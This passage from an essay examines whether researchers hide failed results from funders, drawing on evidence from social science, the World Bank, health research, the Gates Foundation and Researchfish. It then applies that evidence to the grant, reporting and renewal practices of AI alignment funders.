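### Looking for fear of the funder

Neither team set out to test whether researchers feared TESS, but their data offer some evidence. TESS arranges the data collection, so it knows that every funded experiment took place. An author who doesn't write up a null result therefore isn't hiding the experiment from the funder. Franco and colleagues also don't mention TESS among the reasons they list for their 26 authors.

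The applicants whom TESS declined offer a better test. Of those who collected data, 45 percent paid for it themselves, another 45 percent used internal money such as university funds, and only 9 percent had an external grant. This group left 41 percent of its null results unwritten, compared with 28 percent for the TESS-funded group. If researchers hid null results mainly to please outside funders, the declined applicants should have hidden fewer.

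That difference is not statistically significant, and the funded studies had better samples and perhaps better designs, which would make a null result more worth writing up. The figures therefore don't establish that grants make people candid, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of funders caused much of the silence in this field.

Funders have a much clearer effect before they award the money. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017), Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the statements of expected social and economic benefit that funders required in grant applications. Many thought exaggeration was unavoidable when a project had no obvious practical use, as in theoretical physics or literary theory. *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, an article in The Conversation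 about the same interviews, quotes a British professor on such exaggeration: "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes."

Times Higher Education reported that academics "routinely lie and exaggerate" in these statements. Fifty interviews at two universities can't establish how common that is, but they do show that some senior academics, a few of whom had also reviewed such statements, regarded exaggeration as normal practice. Chubb and Watermeyer had no independent record to compare with the statements, which were forecasts rather than reports of results. An inflated forecast seems likely to make an ordinary result look like a failure and so give the researcher a reason to inflate the final report too, but the interviews don't test this.

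### What happens when somebody checks

When a World Bank project ends, the official who supervised it rates it in a completion report. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews some of the projects in depth, usually with a visit to the country. The group's head answers to the Bank's board and can never return to the part of the Bank that runs projects. The group has aimed to review a quarter of projects in this way since 1997, and in 2011 each review took an average of six weeks of staff time.

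Kilby and Michaelowa (2016), in *What influences World Bank project evaluations?*, compared the two ratings for 1,371 projects, treating each rating as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The evaluators overturned 14.6 percent of the staff's satisfactory ratings and 15.4 percent of their unsatisfactory ones. They downgraded more projects (157) than they upgraded (45) because the staff had rated nearly four fifths of the projects satisfactory.

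These similar rates mean that a good rating was about as reliable as a bad one. The reviews left most ratings unchanged, but they still lowered the share of projects rated satisfactory by about 8 percentage points from what the staff had reported.

It is hard to know how much of the 8 points is exaggeration. Evaluators were more likely to pick projects with satisfactory ratings or poor completion reports, so they probably made more downgrades than they would have in a random sample. They also typically arrived one to five years after a project closed, when its benefits might really have faded. But since 1995 the evaluators have validated the staff's ratings before entering them in the database, so they may have corrected some of the most optimistic ones before Kilby and Michaelowa counted them.

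The evaluators are not a perfect standard either. They reviewed more projects in countries popular with tourists. Independent checks are valuable, but evaluators may also have someone to please. A project was 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to receive a satisfactory rating from them if the borrowing country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council at the time. *Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2025) examines whether the Bank used favorable evaluations to keep the cooperation of countries that had helped to found a rival development bank led by China.

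Evidence from charities suggests that checking deters some kinds of misreporting more than others. Burger and Owens (2010), in *Promoting Transparency in the NGO Sector*, compared what 300 charities in Uganda said about themselves with what they did, using data that included assessments by the people the charities served. Misrepresentation was common. Charities were less likely to misrepresent their financial openness when they risked being caught, but the desire to keep a good reputation led them to misrepresent how much they consulted the community.

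The first finding matches the earlier model's prediction about detection. The second suggests that a funder who checks only the accounts may get honest accounts but flattering descriptions of everything else. But the data show only an association, and charities that expect close scrutiny may differ from the rest in other ways.

Burger, Dang and Owens (2017), in *Better performing NGOs do report more accurately*, found that 25 percent of their sample of Ugandan charities had given financial information that might be inaccurate. They looked for suspicious patterns of digits in the accounts, a method that can't distinguish lying from bad bookkeeping. Charities that got better ratings from the people they served were more likely to submit credible figures, which is mildly encouraging for funders who rely on reputation.

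Burger, Dang and Owens also found no link between withholding financial information and reporting it inaccurately. Charities withheld information because they lacked the capacity and skills to provide it. A funder who, like Milgrom's buyer, assumed the worst about withheld information would have punished the disorganized charities and overlooked those that reported false numbers.

### The missing comparison

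The most useful evidence would come from comparing researchers' final grant reports with the publications from the same grants. Hardly anyone seems to have published such a comparison. This is a central gap, because every study described so far omits either what the researchers told their funder or what they told everyone else.

Some studies come close to measuring how candid researchers are with their funders. *A comparison of subgroup analyses in grant applications and publications*, by Boonacker, Hoes and colleagues, compared Dutch researchers' publications with their original proposals. That can reveal a change of plan, but the researchers may have explained the change openly to their funder. According to Scimex's *Is our public research money well spent?*, researchers in New Zealand traced 374 grants from the country's Health Research Council and found that 87 percent had led to some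 public account of the findings. Researchers on the other 13 percent could have stayed silent for any of the three reasons. The 87 percent doesn't measure candor either, since a conference abstract about the half of a project that worked would count as a public account.

An investigator with both the grant report and the paper could begin to tell the causes apart. A failure that appears only in the grant report would suggest that the team trusted its funder and either expected journals to reject the result or couldn't be bothered to write it up. A failure that appears only in the paper would be odd and would suggest that the team feared its funder. The investigator would need another source, such as laboratory notebooks or computing logs, to discover a failure that appears in neither. Few people have tried this comparison, probably because funders generally keep grant reports private.

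For now, the TESS studies best separate the causes, because they show when each null result dropped out and the later one includes researchers with no outside funder. The World Bank and Ugandan studies measure how far people's accounts differ from other evidence, but they don't show whether journals or boredom contributed. Chubb and Watermeyer's interviews connect exaggeration to money most directly, but they cover only exaggeration in promises.

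### How much of this applies to alignment research?

Alignment groups often publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a team can post a null result the day it abandons a project, without persuading a journal editor. That should remove the reason that 15 of Franco and colleagues' 26 authors gave for not writing up null results. If all 15 had written up their results and the other 11 had not, the share of unwritten null results in the earlier TESS group would have been a little over a quarter instead of 65 percent. This estimate is rough because it takes the authors' explanations at face value. However, many alignment researchers also want papers at machine learning conferences, and may hold back a null result because they expect reviewers to dislike it.

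Loss of interest probably keeps alignment researchers from writing up failed work almost as much as it does social scientists. A forum post takes less work than a journal article, but it still takes time that the team could spend on the next experiment. AI models also change so fast that a failed experiment on last year's model can seem hardly worth describing. The fall in unwritten null results at TESS is encouraging because it suggests that researchers can change this habit within a decade or so.

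TESS researchers' apparent lack of fear of their funder is weak evidence about alignment groups, which may have more to lose. A professor whose next TESS proposal fails loses a survey but keeps a salary, while an alignment nonprofit that gets 80 percent of its money from one donor could lose its staff if that donor stopped funding it. The Ugandan charities may be a closer match because they also depend on outside funding, and misrepresentation was common among them. However, Burger and Owens studied claims about openness and consultation, which differ considerably from claims about whether an experiment worked.

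World Bank staff gave ratings that were somewhat too favorable even though they knew that evaluators might spend weeks checking them. Alignment teams rarely face such checks, so their private assessments are probably at least a little too favorable as well. The 8-point figure shouldn't be applied to alignment, because alignment results are much harder to check than a road or a school.

The interviews about grant applications may apply more directly to alignment research. The academics interviewed felt the most pressure to exaggerate when the benefits of their work were remote, and alignment proposals often have to explain how an experiment today would reduce a danger from systems that don't exist yet. Hazell's impression that most applicants were relatively honest is a reason not to assume that exaggeration is widespread, though he handled policy grants.

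Alignment research has no figures comparable to the TESS percentages because nobody has published a list of the projects that alignment groups began. A reader of the forums can count only the failures that groups chose to describe. The funders' files come closest to a full list, but they would miss a project that a team started and dropped without telling anyone.

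## How do funders influence what researchers publish?

Funders can influence the published record in three ways. They can press a researcher to delay, soften or drop a result. They can select researchers whose methods and opinions they already like, and then leave them alone. Researchers may also censor themselves, even if the funder has done nothing.

Direct pressure usually leaves some evidence, such as an email, a contract clause or a researcher who remembers a phone call. Anyone can check a list of grants for signs that a funder selects researchers who share its views, but the pattern is easy to misread because those researchers might have written the same things with other funding. Self-censorship is the hardest to detect. To an outsider, researchers who are afraid to disagree with their funder look much like researchers who agree with it, and telling them apart would require knowing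 what they would have said without the grant.

### Pressure after the results are in

One count of direct pressure from funders comes from health research. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers from 208 published trials about how their funders had behaved when it came to reporting the results. The trials tested programs meant to change people's diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or drug use. Researchers from 104 trials responded. Of the 98 who answered the questions about suppression, 18 (18 percent) reported at least one of seven kinds, and some reported several.

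| What the funder did | Researchers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish because the results were unfavorable | 9 |
| Asked for conclusions closer to its own interests | 6 |
| Delayed reporting until a better time, such as after an election | 5 |
| Tried to discredit members of the team | 4 |
| Asked the researcher to leave out unfavorable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged presentations to interested groups | 3 |
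| Demanded changes to methods or analysis that would favor its interests | 2 |

Half the authors did not respond, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of them had experienced suppression, to 59 percent, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think that 18 percent is too low, partly because they found authors through published papers and so could not reach anyone whose funder had kept a trial entirely unpublished. But the figure could also be too high, because they counted an answer of "a little" as suppression and did not ask how funders had shown reluctance. Some of the cases they counted may have involved only mild disappointment at a null result.

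No researcher with philanthropic funding reported any suppression, but the sample included so few trials with such funding that this is almost no evidence about foundations. Times Higher Education's *Government funders 'suppressing health research'* (2021) took it as a sign that governments are far more inclined to suppress research than companies or philanthropists are. McCrabb and colleagues don't state how many of the trials had philanthropic funding, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. Their comparison of funders covered about 74 trials, and 68 or 69 of these either had government funding or came from papers that named no funder. That leaves only five or six trials for philanthropy and industry together. Even if each of six trials had an 18 percent chance of suppression, there would be a 30 percent chance of finding none.

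Researchers reported suppression in 19 percent of trials funded by dedicated research agencies and 28 percent of those funded by other government bodies, such as health departments and local councils. We might expect this because a health department that runs a program has more to lose than a research agency does from learning that the program doesn't work. But the difference could easily be due to chance.

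Yazahmeidi and Holman had asked 302 public health academics at 17 Australian universities similar questions in 2006. Holman (2008) reports in *An end to suppressing public health information* that 64 of them (21 percent) had experienced government suppression of their research, in 85 instances. By the academics' account, the agency succeeded in 87 percent of cases. In nearly half, they believed the agency had objected because the work drew attention to failings in health services.

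The figures of 18 and 21 percent aren't directly comparable, because the Australian academics were describing five and a half years of work, whereas McCrabb and colleagues asked about a single trial. The rate per project may therefore be higher than the Australian survey suggests. The Australian survey has the same weakness, since fewer than half of the academics responded.

The Australian agencies usually had some formal hold over the research. They supplied the data, commissioned the work on condition that they controlled its release, or had employees on the research team. Kypri (2015), in *Suppression clauses in university health research*, describes one contract that would have let a government agency own the intellectual property, prohibit publication and shut down the project without explanation. The funder called it a standard contract. Kypri, who later worked on the survey of trials,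 thinks the university would probably have signed it. But the researchers negotiated at length, and the agency gave up all three clauses. Funders can remove this kind of pressure fairly easily, and outsiders can check whether they have if the grant agreements are public.

Employers seem to influence what researchers publish more than funders do. McCrabb and colleagues review a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists in which 34 percent of government respondents and 30 percent of industry respondents reported suppression, compared with 5 percent at universities. In a Canadian survey, 24 percent of federal scientists said they had been asked to exclude findings from their reports. If alignment research is similar, direct pressure is a bigger risk for a researcher employed by an AI company than for one at a nonprofit with a grant. These surveys measure direct pressure, so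 they would miss a researcher who dropped an awkward finding before any funder saw it.

### Sponsors with something to sell

The best-known evidence that funding affects results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, reviewed comparisons between drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers and studies with other funding. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results for a product's effectiveness (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported favorable effectiveness results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

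Sloppy methods don't seem to explain this. By the standard measures of bias, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others, and somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

The review cannot separate the three channels, and probably all of them contribute. A company can fund trials that it expects to favor its drug, perhaps by comparing it with a weak rival. This selection happens before there is any result to suppress. The company can also apply direct pressure by keeping an unfavorable trial out of the journals. An academic who hopes for another contract may, without being asked, write a more favorable conclusion than the data support.

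The survey *Attitudes and practices of public health academics towards research funding* gives some reason to think that direct pressure is the smaller part of funders' influence on what researchers publish. Almost 20 percent of respondents had received money from for-profit organizations, usually drug companies. Some had obtained results unfavorable to the company, and most of this group said they had published the results without delay. But few of the academics who received the survey completed it, and those whom companies had silenced might have been the least willing to respond.

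A drug company can lose a great deal of money when a trial fails, but a foundation that funds alignment research has no product to sell. It has already spent the grant when a method fails, and learning of the failure can save it money. The figure of 1.27 therefore should not be applied to alignment grants, even as a rough guess.

Foundations do have other reasons to prefer good news. A grantmaker who argued for a project to senior colleagues may not enjoy telling them it failed, and a foundation that has publicly backed a strategy may be slow to accept that it is wrong. These motives are weaker than a drug company's and vary among grantmakers. Donors who own shares in AI companies are more like drug companies, but even those shares give grantees little reason to hide a failed interpretability project.

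### Malaria and the Gates Foundation

Malaria research resembles alignment research more closely, since one foundation with no product to sell came to dominate it. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) reports that the world spent only $84 million a year on malaria research in the late 1990s. The Gates Foundation then helped roughly triple that amount.

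In 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria program, complained about the Gates Foundation's influence in a memo to the WHO's director general. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported on it in February 2008. According to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?*, Kochi wrote that the world's top malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" in which each scientist's funding was linked to that of the others. He argued that this gave them an interest in protecting one another's work, and that it was becoming hard to get an independent view of the science. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) adds that he feared the WHO could lose its role in making policy.

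The foundation replied that it held no researchers captive and actively encouraged external review. This may well be true, but it doesn't quite answer Kochi. In these accounts, he complained of selection combined with a kind of self-censorship in which scientists go easy on one another because they share a funder, but he did not accuse the foundation of asking anyone to change a result. The problem he described could arise even if the funder wanted harsh reviews. It is a plausible risk in alignment too, where the people best qualified to judge a team's failed project may well depend on the same main funder.

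Kochi was not a neutral observer, since he was defending his own organization's authority, and his memo is an accusation, not a study. The memo is also a small example of private candor, because the WHO itself received large amounts of Gates money and Kochi's criticism became public only because it leaked.

McCoy and colleagues examined 1,094 global health grants, worth $8.95 billion, that the foundation had awarded from 1998 to 2007. Twenty organizations received 65 percent of the money. PATH, a health nonprofit in Seattle, received $949 million. The researchers asked whether organizations like PATH might be better described as agents of the foundation than as independent grantees. They also wrote that the foundation seemed to award money largely through "personal networks and relationships" rather than independent peer review.

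The evidence for this last claim, about selection, is thin. McCoy and colleagues worked from short grant descriptions on the foundation's websites, which can show who received money but not how the foundation chose them. A group of malaria researchers with major Gates awards disputed the claim in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to the same journal. In their experience, good relationships with project officers did not make the review less rigorous. They also objected that the analysis ignored money passed to other recipients. In six programs they worked on, most of the funding went to developing countries, although the official recipients were European or American institutions.

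These researchers knew much more about the foundation's review process than McCoy and colleagues did, but they also belonged to the group Kochi had accused of protecting its own members. Grantees might have written the same letter whether they were content or afraid, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The foundation could have explained how it chose its grantees. The Lancet, which published the analysis, said in an editorial that it regretted that the foundation had declined an invitation to respond.

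There is better evidence that the Gates Foundation influenced which subjects researchers studied. After Bill and Melinda Gates called in 2007 for malaria to be eradicated, the foundation heavily emphasized a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, even though vaccinated people could still catch it. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria* describes this as part of a wider change in research priorities.

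Grants to the WHO show a similar pattern. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that researchers at Queen Mary University of London counted 640 Gates Foundation grants to the organization between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. According to BMJ Group, more than half the money went to polio and vaccine projects, while health systems and noncommunicable diseases received relatively little. The foundation provided 9.5 percent of the WHO's revenue from 2010 through 2023, a much smaller share than Good Ventures provides to many alignment groups.

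Funders have to choose what to support, and their choices can distort what a field learns about failure even if everyone is honest. If an approach on Coefficient Giving's list of research it wants to fund is mistaken, the skeptics who would have looked hardest for its flaws may have trouble getting money to do so, and most of the people testing it will have expected it to work. Approaches missing from the list may have few recorded failures only because few people tried them. Rewarding candor wouldn't fix this, because nobody has hidden anything.

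### The "Bill Chill"

Many global health experts praise the Gates Foundation, at least in public, but the political scientist Jeremy Youde told Undark (2025) that some of this praise may come from a "Bill Chill," in which recipients of the foundation's money hold back their criticism. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* noted in 2011 that people can see critical analysis of foundations as "biting the hand that feeds us."

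The second edition of Global Health Watch (2008), an alternative report on world health, interviewed 21 experts from universities, nonprofits, governments and the WHO for its chapter on the Gates Foundation. All 21 asked for anonymity or preferred to speak off the record. Several described specific incidents but asked for them to be left out, because the details could have revealed who was speaking.

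This looks like self-censorship, although some of the untold incidents may have involved direct pressure. Readers can't tell, because the witnesses were too worried to let anyone describe what happened. The interviews also had no comparison group. Officials ask for anonymity on many subjects, and 21 people discussing a government donor might have done the same. McCoy was also one of the book's editors, so the chapter and his later analysis of the grants are not fully independent of each other.

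Later research has added little. No published survey seems to have measured how often the Gates Foundation's grantees hold back criticism, or compared them with similar researchers who have other funding. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (2025) relied on public data, which don't include the details of grant contracts or of what the foundation and its grantees say to each other. It concluded that these data give only a limited understanding of how far the foundation directs its grantees. Interviews would help, but the foundation's staff seem reluctant to give them.

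*Global health nonsense* (2022) argues that global health organizations, think tanks and universities feel increasingly compelled to project success to attract funding, and that independent analysis becomes harder to publish as the field relies on fewer funders. This is the judgment of people who know the field well, but the paper offers no count to support it.

The journalist Tim Schwab and the sociologist Linsey McGoey have each written a book criticizing the foundation. But a journalist doesn't need a global health grant, and McCoy and his colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. Critics who don't need the foundation's money are freer to speak, roughly as the earlier model of outside options would predict. Their criticism therefore does little to show that grantees feel free to say the same things.

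*The Chilling Effect* (2008) offers better evidence of self-censorship, from a different dispute. It examines American researchers after members of Congress and a lobbying group called the Traditional Values Coalition publicly attacked their federally funded work, much of which was about sex. A majority reported that they had censored themselves afterward. More than half had removed controversial language from grant applications, and many had reframed studies or dropped subjects. A few had changed jobs.

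These researchers generally saw their actions as important and even necessary when applying for federal money. The attack came from politicians and campaigners, so this evidence doesn't show that funders alone frighten people. It also covers only researchers whom the attackers had singled out. Still, it suggests how a single public episode might affect a field for years. A researcher who drops a subject will never have a failed project on it to report, and someone who later reads the grants list could easily attribute the subject's absence to the funder's choices.

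### Complaints about Researchfish

Researchfish is an online service through which researchers tell funders what came of their grants. In March 2022, after some British academics complained on Twitter about how long it took to use, the company's account answered several of them with a stock reply that included the sentence "We have shared our concerns with your funder." Some academics deleted their tweets and apologized, according to Times Higher Education, and some feared that funders had blacklisted them.

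The funders at first appeared to side with the academics. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, raised concerns with Researchfish, as did the National Institute for Health and Care Research and the charity Cancer Research UK. Research Professional News' *UKRI, NIHR, and CRUK confirm they have contacted service* notes that the company had by then apologized twice.

UKRI then admitted that it had been involved all along. After some abusive tweets in 2018, UKRI staff and company staff had discussed sharing "abusive, threatening or offensive" messages so that UKRI could suggest the senders reconsider their language. UKRI found six cases in four years, and in three of them it had contacted the academic or the university. Two of those academics had deleted their tweets. UKRI apologized, ended the practice and said that the tweets had never affected a grant.

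Documents released afterward made this sound less gentle. Research Professional News reported that UKRI told Researchfish "we got the result we needed" after an academic deleted a tweet. It also reported, in *Funder and impact tracker representatives had agreed to "escalate" actions*, that staff at both organisations had agreed to "escalate" matters when tweets stayed up. One complaint concerned a rude but far from threatening tweet by James Loxley, a professor of literature at Edinburgh, who had sworn at Researchfish and added, "It's not even a real fish." Researchfish's parent company told UKRI that the tweet had caused its support team "considerable distress" and urged UKRI to persuade him to remove it.

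The three contacts were direct pressure, which UKRI acknowledged was wrong. The deletions that followed the stock reply were closer to self-censorship because, although the company had prompted them, no funder had contacted those academics. The affair concerned criticism of a service the funder used. Nobody tried to change a research result, and the affair provides no evidence about whether academics reported failures honestly through Researchfish.

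The UKRI case shows how little a funder may need to do to influence what researchers publish. UKRI followed up only three tweets in four years, yet a short message from a contractor was enough to make people delete what they had written. UKRI may be right that no grant was ever at risk, but an academic reading that message could not check, and deleting a tweet must have seemed a small sacrifice to avoid the risk.

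## What do alignment funders say about failure?

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of alignment researchers, explained its general view of failure at length years before it became Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in *Hits-based giving* (2016) that philanthropy may resemble venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy would value equally a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. It was willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the possible benefit was large enough.

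Karnofsky also wanted to support strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than pay less remarkable people to carry out plans that Open Philanthropy liked. Grantees would presumably welcome this, but a grant then depends on the funder's judgment of the people as much as of the project, so when the project fails, the funder also learns something about the people.

The current version of the essay, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the example about the 500 deaths but is more cautious. Karnofsky had written of backing "many failures per success." Coefficient Giving now expects some of its grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favor safer projects.

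Two of Coefficient Giving's current principles matter more to a team whose project has failed. It looks for strong track records because it has found that "past performance predicts future results." It also doesn't fund a project if its staff aren't sure what success would look like. That rule is sensible for most charities, but it could push an alignment team to promise a clearer result than the research can deliver.

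### The 2025 call and the 2026 letter

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) acknowledges that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, had failed to produce AI agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals, and that interpretability had found few practical uses in which it beat simpler methods. It also offers money for "stress tests" of the best current alignment techniques, so a team that showed one of them didn't work would have done what the funder wanted.

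A team whose own technique fails is in a different position. The call's synopsis and application instructions cover grants of $50,000 to $5 million but don't mention null results or renewal. A separate guide describes what the funder wanted in each research area. The type of grant may matter, because a research organization with general support can drop a failing project and report on its other work, while a team funded for a single project of six months to two years has only that project to show.

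In the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving, Berger recalled that the early AI safety grantees had "a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches" when the funding felt highly speculative. For 2026, he described a tension between giving existing grantees more money and creating new organizations, since both take grantmakers' time. He expected growth and additional donors to tempt his staff to become more cautious, and he wanted them to keep making some odd-looking bets. He made several admissions about the funder itself, including that its technical AI safety team had a slow start, but named no grant that failed.

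### The smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund has no shared grantmaking criteria. One of its managers said in 2025 that the fund deliberately includes people with different principles, and that his own were spread across many forum comments. An applicant would have to piece together each manager's attitude to failure without knowing which of them would read the application.

One of the fund's managers scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. The required average was between 2.0 and 2.5 for some time and later rose to 2.9. A team that scored 2.6 both before and after the increase could therefore have won a grant the first time and been refused one the second, although the managers' opinion of its work had not changed.

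At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the recommenders also reach their own judgments. Applicants have received anonymous comments from them and a chance to answer one round of questions. Neither fund's procedure guarantees anything to a team that has failed, but having several judges makes it more likely that one will see the failure as a reasonable attempt.

### Forgiving the bet and judging the team

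A funder can accept that a project failed and still reasonably think less of the team. In a hypothetical example, half of all teams are strong and half are weak. On a long shot, strong teams succeed 20 percent of the time and weak ones 5 percent. Failing at a long shot lowers a team's chance of being strong only from 50 percent to about 46 percent, because most teams of either kind fail. On an easier project, where strong teams succeed 90 percent of the time and weak ones 50 percent, a failure would lower the chance to about 17 percent. A funder that really bets on long shots should therefore hardly hold a single failure against a team.

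However, renewal also depends on the competing applicants. In the same example, a team whose long shot succeeded has an 80 percent chance of being strong, and a new applicant has a 50 percent chance. The team that failed now ranks below both, even though the funder has barely changed its opinion of that team. A funder can therefore tolerate failure across its portfolio and still refuse most of the grantees who failed. A detailed account of what went wrong could help the team if it shows that the idea got a fair test, and could hurt the team otherwise.

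In Open Philanthropy's *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, Davis (2018) wrote that grantees in fields such as science often do roughly what they said they would and still fall short, and that this is "fine and exactly what we expect." But Davis also wrote that what the staff learned about a grant's execution and results played "a central part" in deciding whether to renew it.

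Davis gives one example of a grant that Open Philanthropy did not renew after a shortfall. A group called Protect the People had hoped to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, but it helped 58. American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than Open Philanthropy had expected, and the visa process was more troublesome. Open Philanthropy ended its support largely because of these two problems, though Davis doesn't blame the group for either. Two of the farms later secured 59 visas for Haitian workers, and Davis acknowledges in a footnote that Open Philanthropy may have withdrawn too early.

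In other cases, an inconclusive result did not prevent renewal. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for three policy groups, including the Niskanen Center, although their check-ins had produced no major news. These examples are old and none involves alignment, but they suggest that a funder can be sincere when it writes about tolerating failure and still stop funding a grantee that was not at fault.

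### Reports and renewals

Most grantees don't have to write a formal report, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. A grantmaker usually contacts them about every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about their progress and any "challenges encountered." Some grants, especially small ones, involve no check-ins. The law requires written reports for certain grants, such as those to individuals, but these reports may not reach the people who decide on renewal. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises grantees to spend minimal time on reports to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays out some of the money, because Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see those reports.

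This arrangement spares researchers a lot of paperwork, and many people would find it easier to mention a problem on the phone than in writing. But it may make it impossible, for many alignment grants, to compare what researchers tell their funder with what they publish, a comparison that is missing from other sciences. The best substitutes would be the grantmakers' notes and forecasts. In 2018 Davis wrote that investigators considering a renewal would score the predictions they had made when they recommended the original grant.

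When considering a renewal, Coefficient Giving investigates again, focusing more on what has happened since the last grant. In its description of the process, it does not explain how much weight it gives to failure. It mentions "research transparency guidelines" that grantees must follow but does not describe them there. A rule about publishing null results would fit in such guidelines.

The most detailed instructions on renewal come from a program outside alignment. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* asks for a budget, goals for the next two years, and a list of the group's top accomplishments with evidence of progress toward its earlier goals. It doesn't ask for failures, though a grantmaker follows up with questions. A group could easily take this as an invitation to report selectively, even if the grantmaker would be glad to hear about failures too.

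When the same program declines to renew a renewable grant, it often provides a year of funding at the existing annual level. It doesn't guarantee this, and the alignment team may have a different practice. Such exit grants could make teams much more candid about failure. In the earlier model, the cost of admitting a failure was 12.6 for a team with one main funder. If a renewal lasts two years and every refused team receives a one-year exit grant worth half as much, the cost falls to 100 × 0.14 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5), or 5.6, the same as for a team with several funders and no exit grants. An exit grant that the funder only "often" gives would help less, because a worried team might not count on it.

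Coefficient Giving also makes a few "experimental" farm animal grants of up to $300,000. Grantees know from the start that they can't renew these grants, so a candid report can't lose them a renewal, although it might influence a later application.

### Refusals and the missing rubrics

In June 2025 the head of a Washington AI policy group that had just suspended its work for lack of money accused the largest AI safety funders of relying on intuition. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges followed a written rubric. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and the organizers published the final scores. He found nothing comparable at Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or two other funders.

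The rejection letters his group received support him on this point. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas and said it had doubts about the group's political skills and lobbying record, but gave no scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard letter saying it had too many applications to offer feedback. He may be biased because his group was turned down, and the group did advocacy rather than alignment research. However, Apart Research, which does technical safety work, has also described limited feedback from Open Philanthropy.

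Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, and said that it weighed them holistically. A failed project could count against a team under either of these criteria, and the applicant had no way of knowing by how much. Hazell adds that an applicant may also be refused because a donor has firm preferences against work that the grantmaker would like to support.

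The grantmakers who replied to the criticism had some reasonable objections. One feared that groups would chase explicit targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another had concluded that nobody could reliably estimate the cost-effectiveness of such work, so grantmakers mostly had to make their best qualitative guess. A third doubted that any functional fund used formalized criteria, but several foundations do, and they publish them. The critic had shared a draft with the five funders before publication, and he said their corrections did not change his main point.

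A rubric's contents matter more for candor than its existence. Any clear rubric would help teams that overestimate the penalty for failure. But a rubric like the one for apartments would give an honest null result a low score and fit badly with a policy of funding projects that will probably fail. A rubric that gave points for a well-run test and a full account of it would avoid this problem. Grantmakers would still have to judge how good the test was, so some subjectivity would remain.

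### The funders' own openness

Open Philanthropy once expected to publish an in-depth review of how each grant had performed. It dropped the plan, and Davis explained that the success or failure of a single risky grant wasn't very informative. That's a fair point about one grant, but reviews of a hundred alignment grants could be very informative.

By 2016, Open Philanthropy had stopped explaining every grant in detail. Karnofsky gave several reasons in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). The arguments for grants had become harder to summarize, and two blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours. Public readers offered few useful criticisms, so the staff relied on specialists. Publishing could also help a grantee's opponents or damage Open Philanthropy's reputation, and he named AI risk as a subject on which people could easily misunderstand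 the organization. He still wanted philanthropists to discuss their results and mistakes in public, but in a later essay, *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he wrote that he had come to see "both less benefit and more cost" in public discussion.

Funders have published less detail about their grants since then. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* announced that most pages about grants to individuals would no longer name them, and staff also removed names from some older pages. Coefficient Giving still lists the vast majority of its grants, but it stopped producing summary pages for most of them in mid-2025. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers used to publish their reasons for making grants, but its parent organization replaced those reports with a database of recipients, amounts and short project summaries, as staff member calebp explained in *EA Funds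 has a Public Grants Database* (2022).

Coefficient Giving acknowledges disappointments in other areas. Its work on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria hasn't yet saved lives, Congress never authorized most of the pandemic funding its grantees campaigned for, and some of its science projects stalled. It names no grantee in these examples, and none of them is from alignment. Leaving out names may be partly a kindness, because a group that the largest funder publicly called a failure would find it harder to raise money elsewhere. But Coefficient Giving could publish how many alignment projects failed, and the usual reasons, without naming anyone.

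The staff evidently have such information. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they list the job's attractions, including a decade of watching what impact grants "did or didn't have" and access to private information about grantees. Other researchers don't have this information and might repeat one of those failures.

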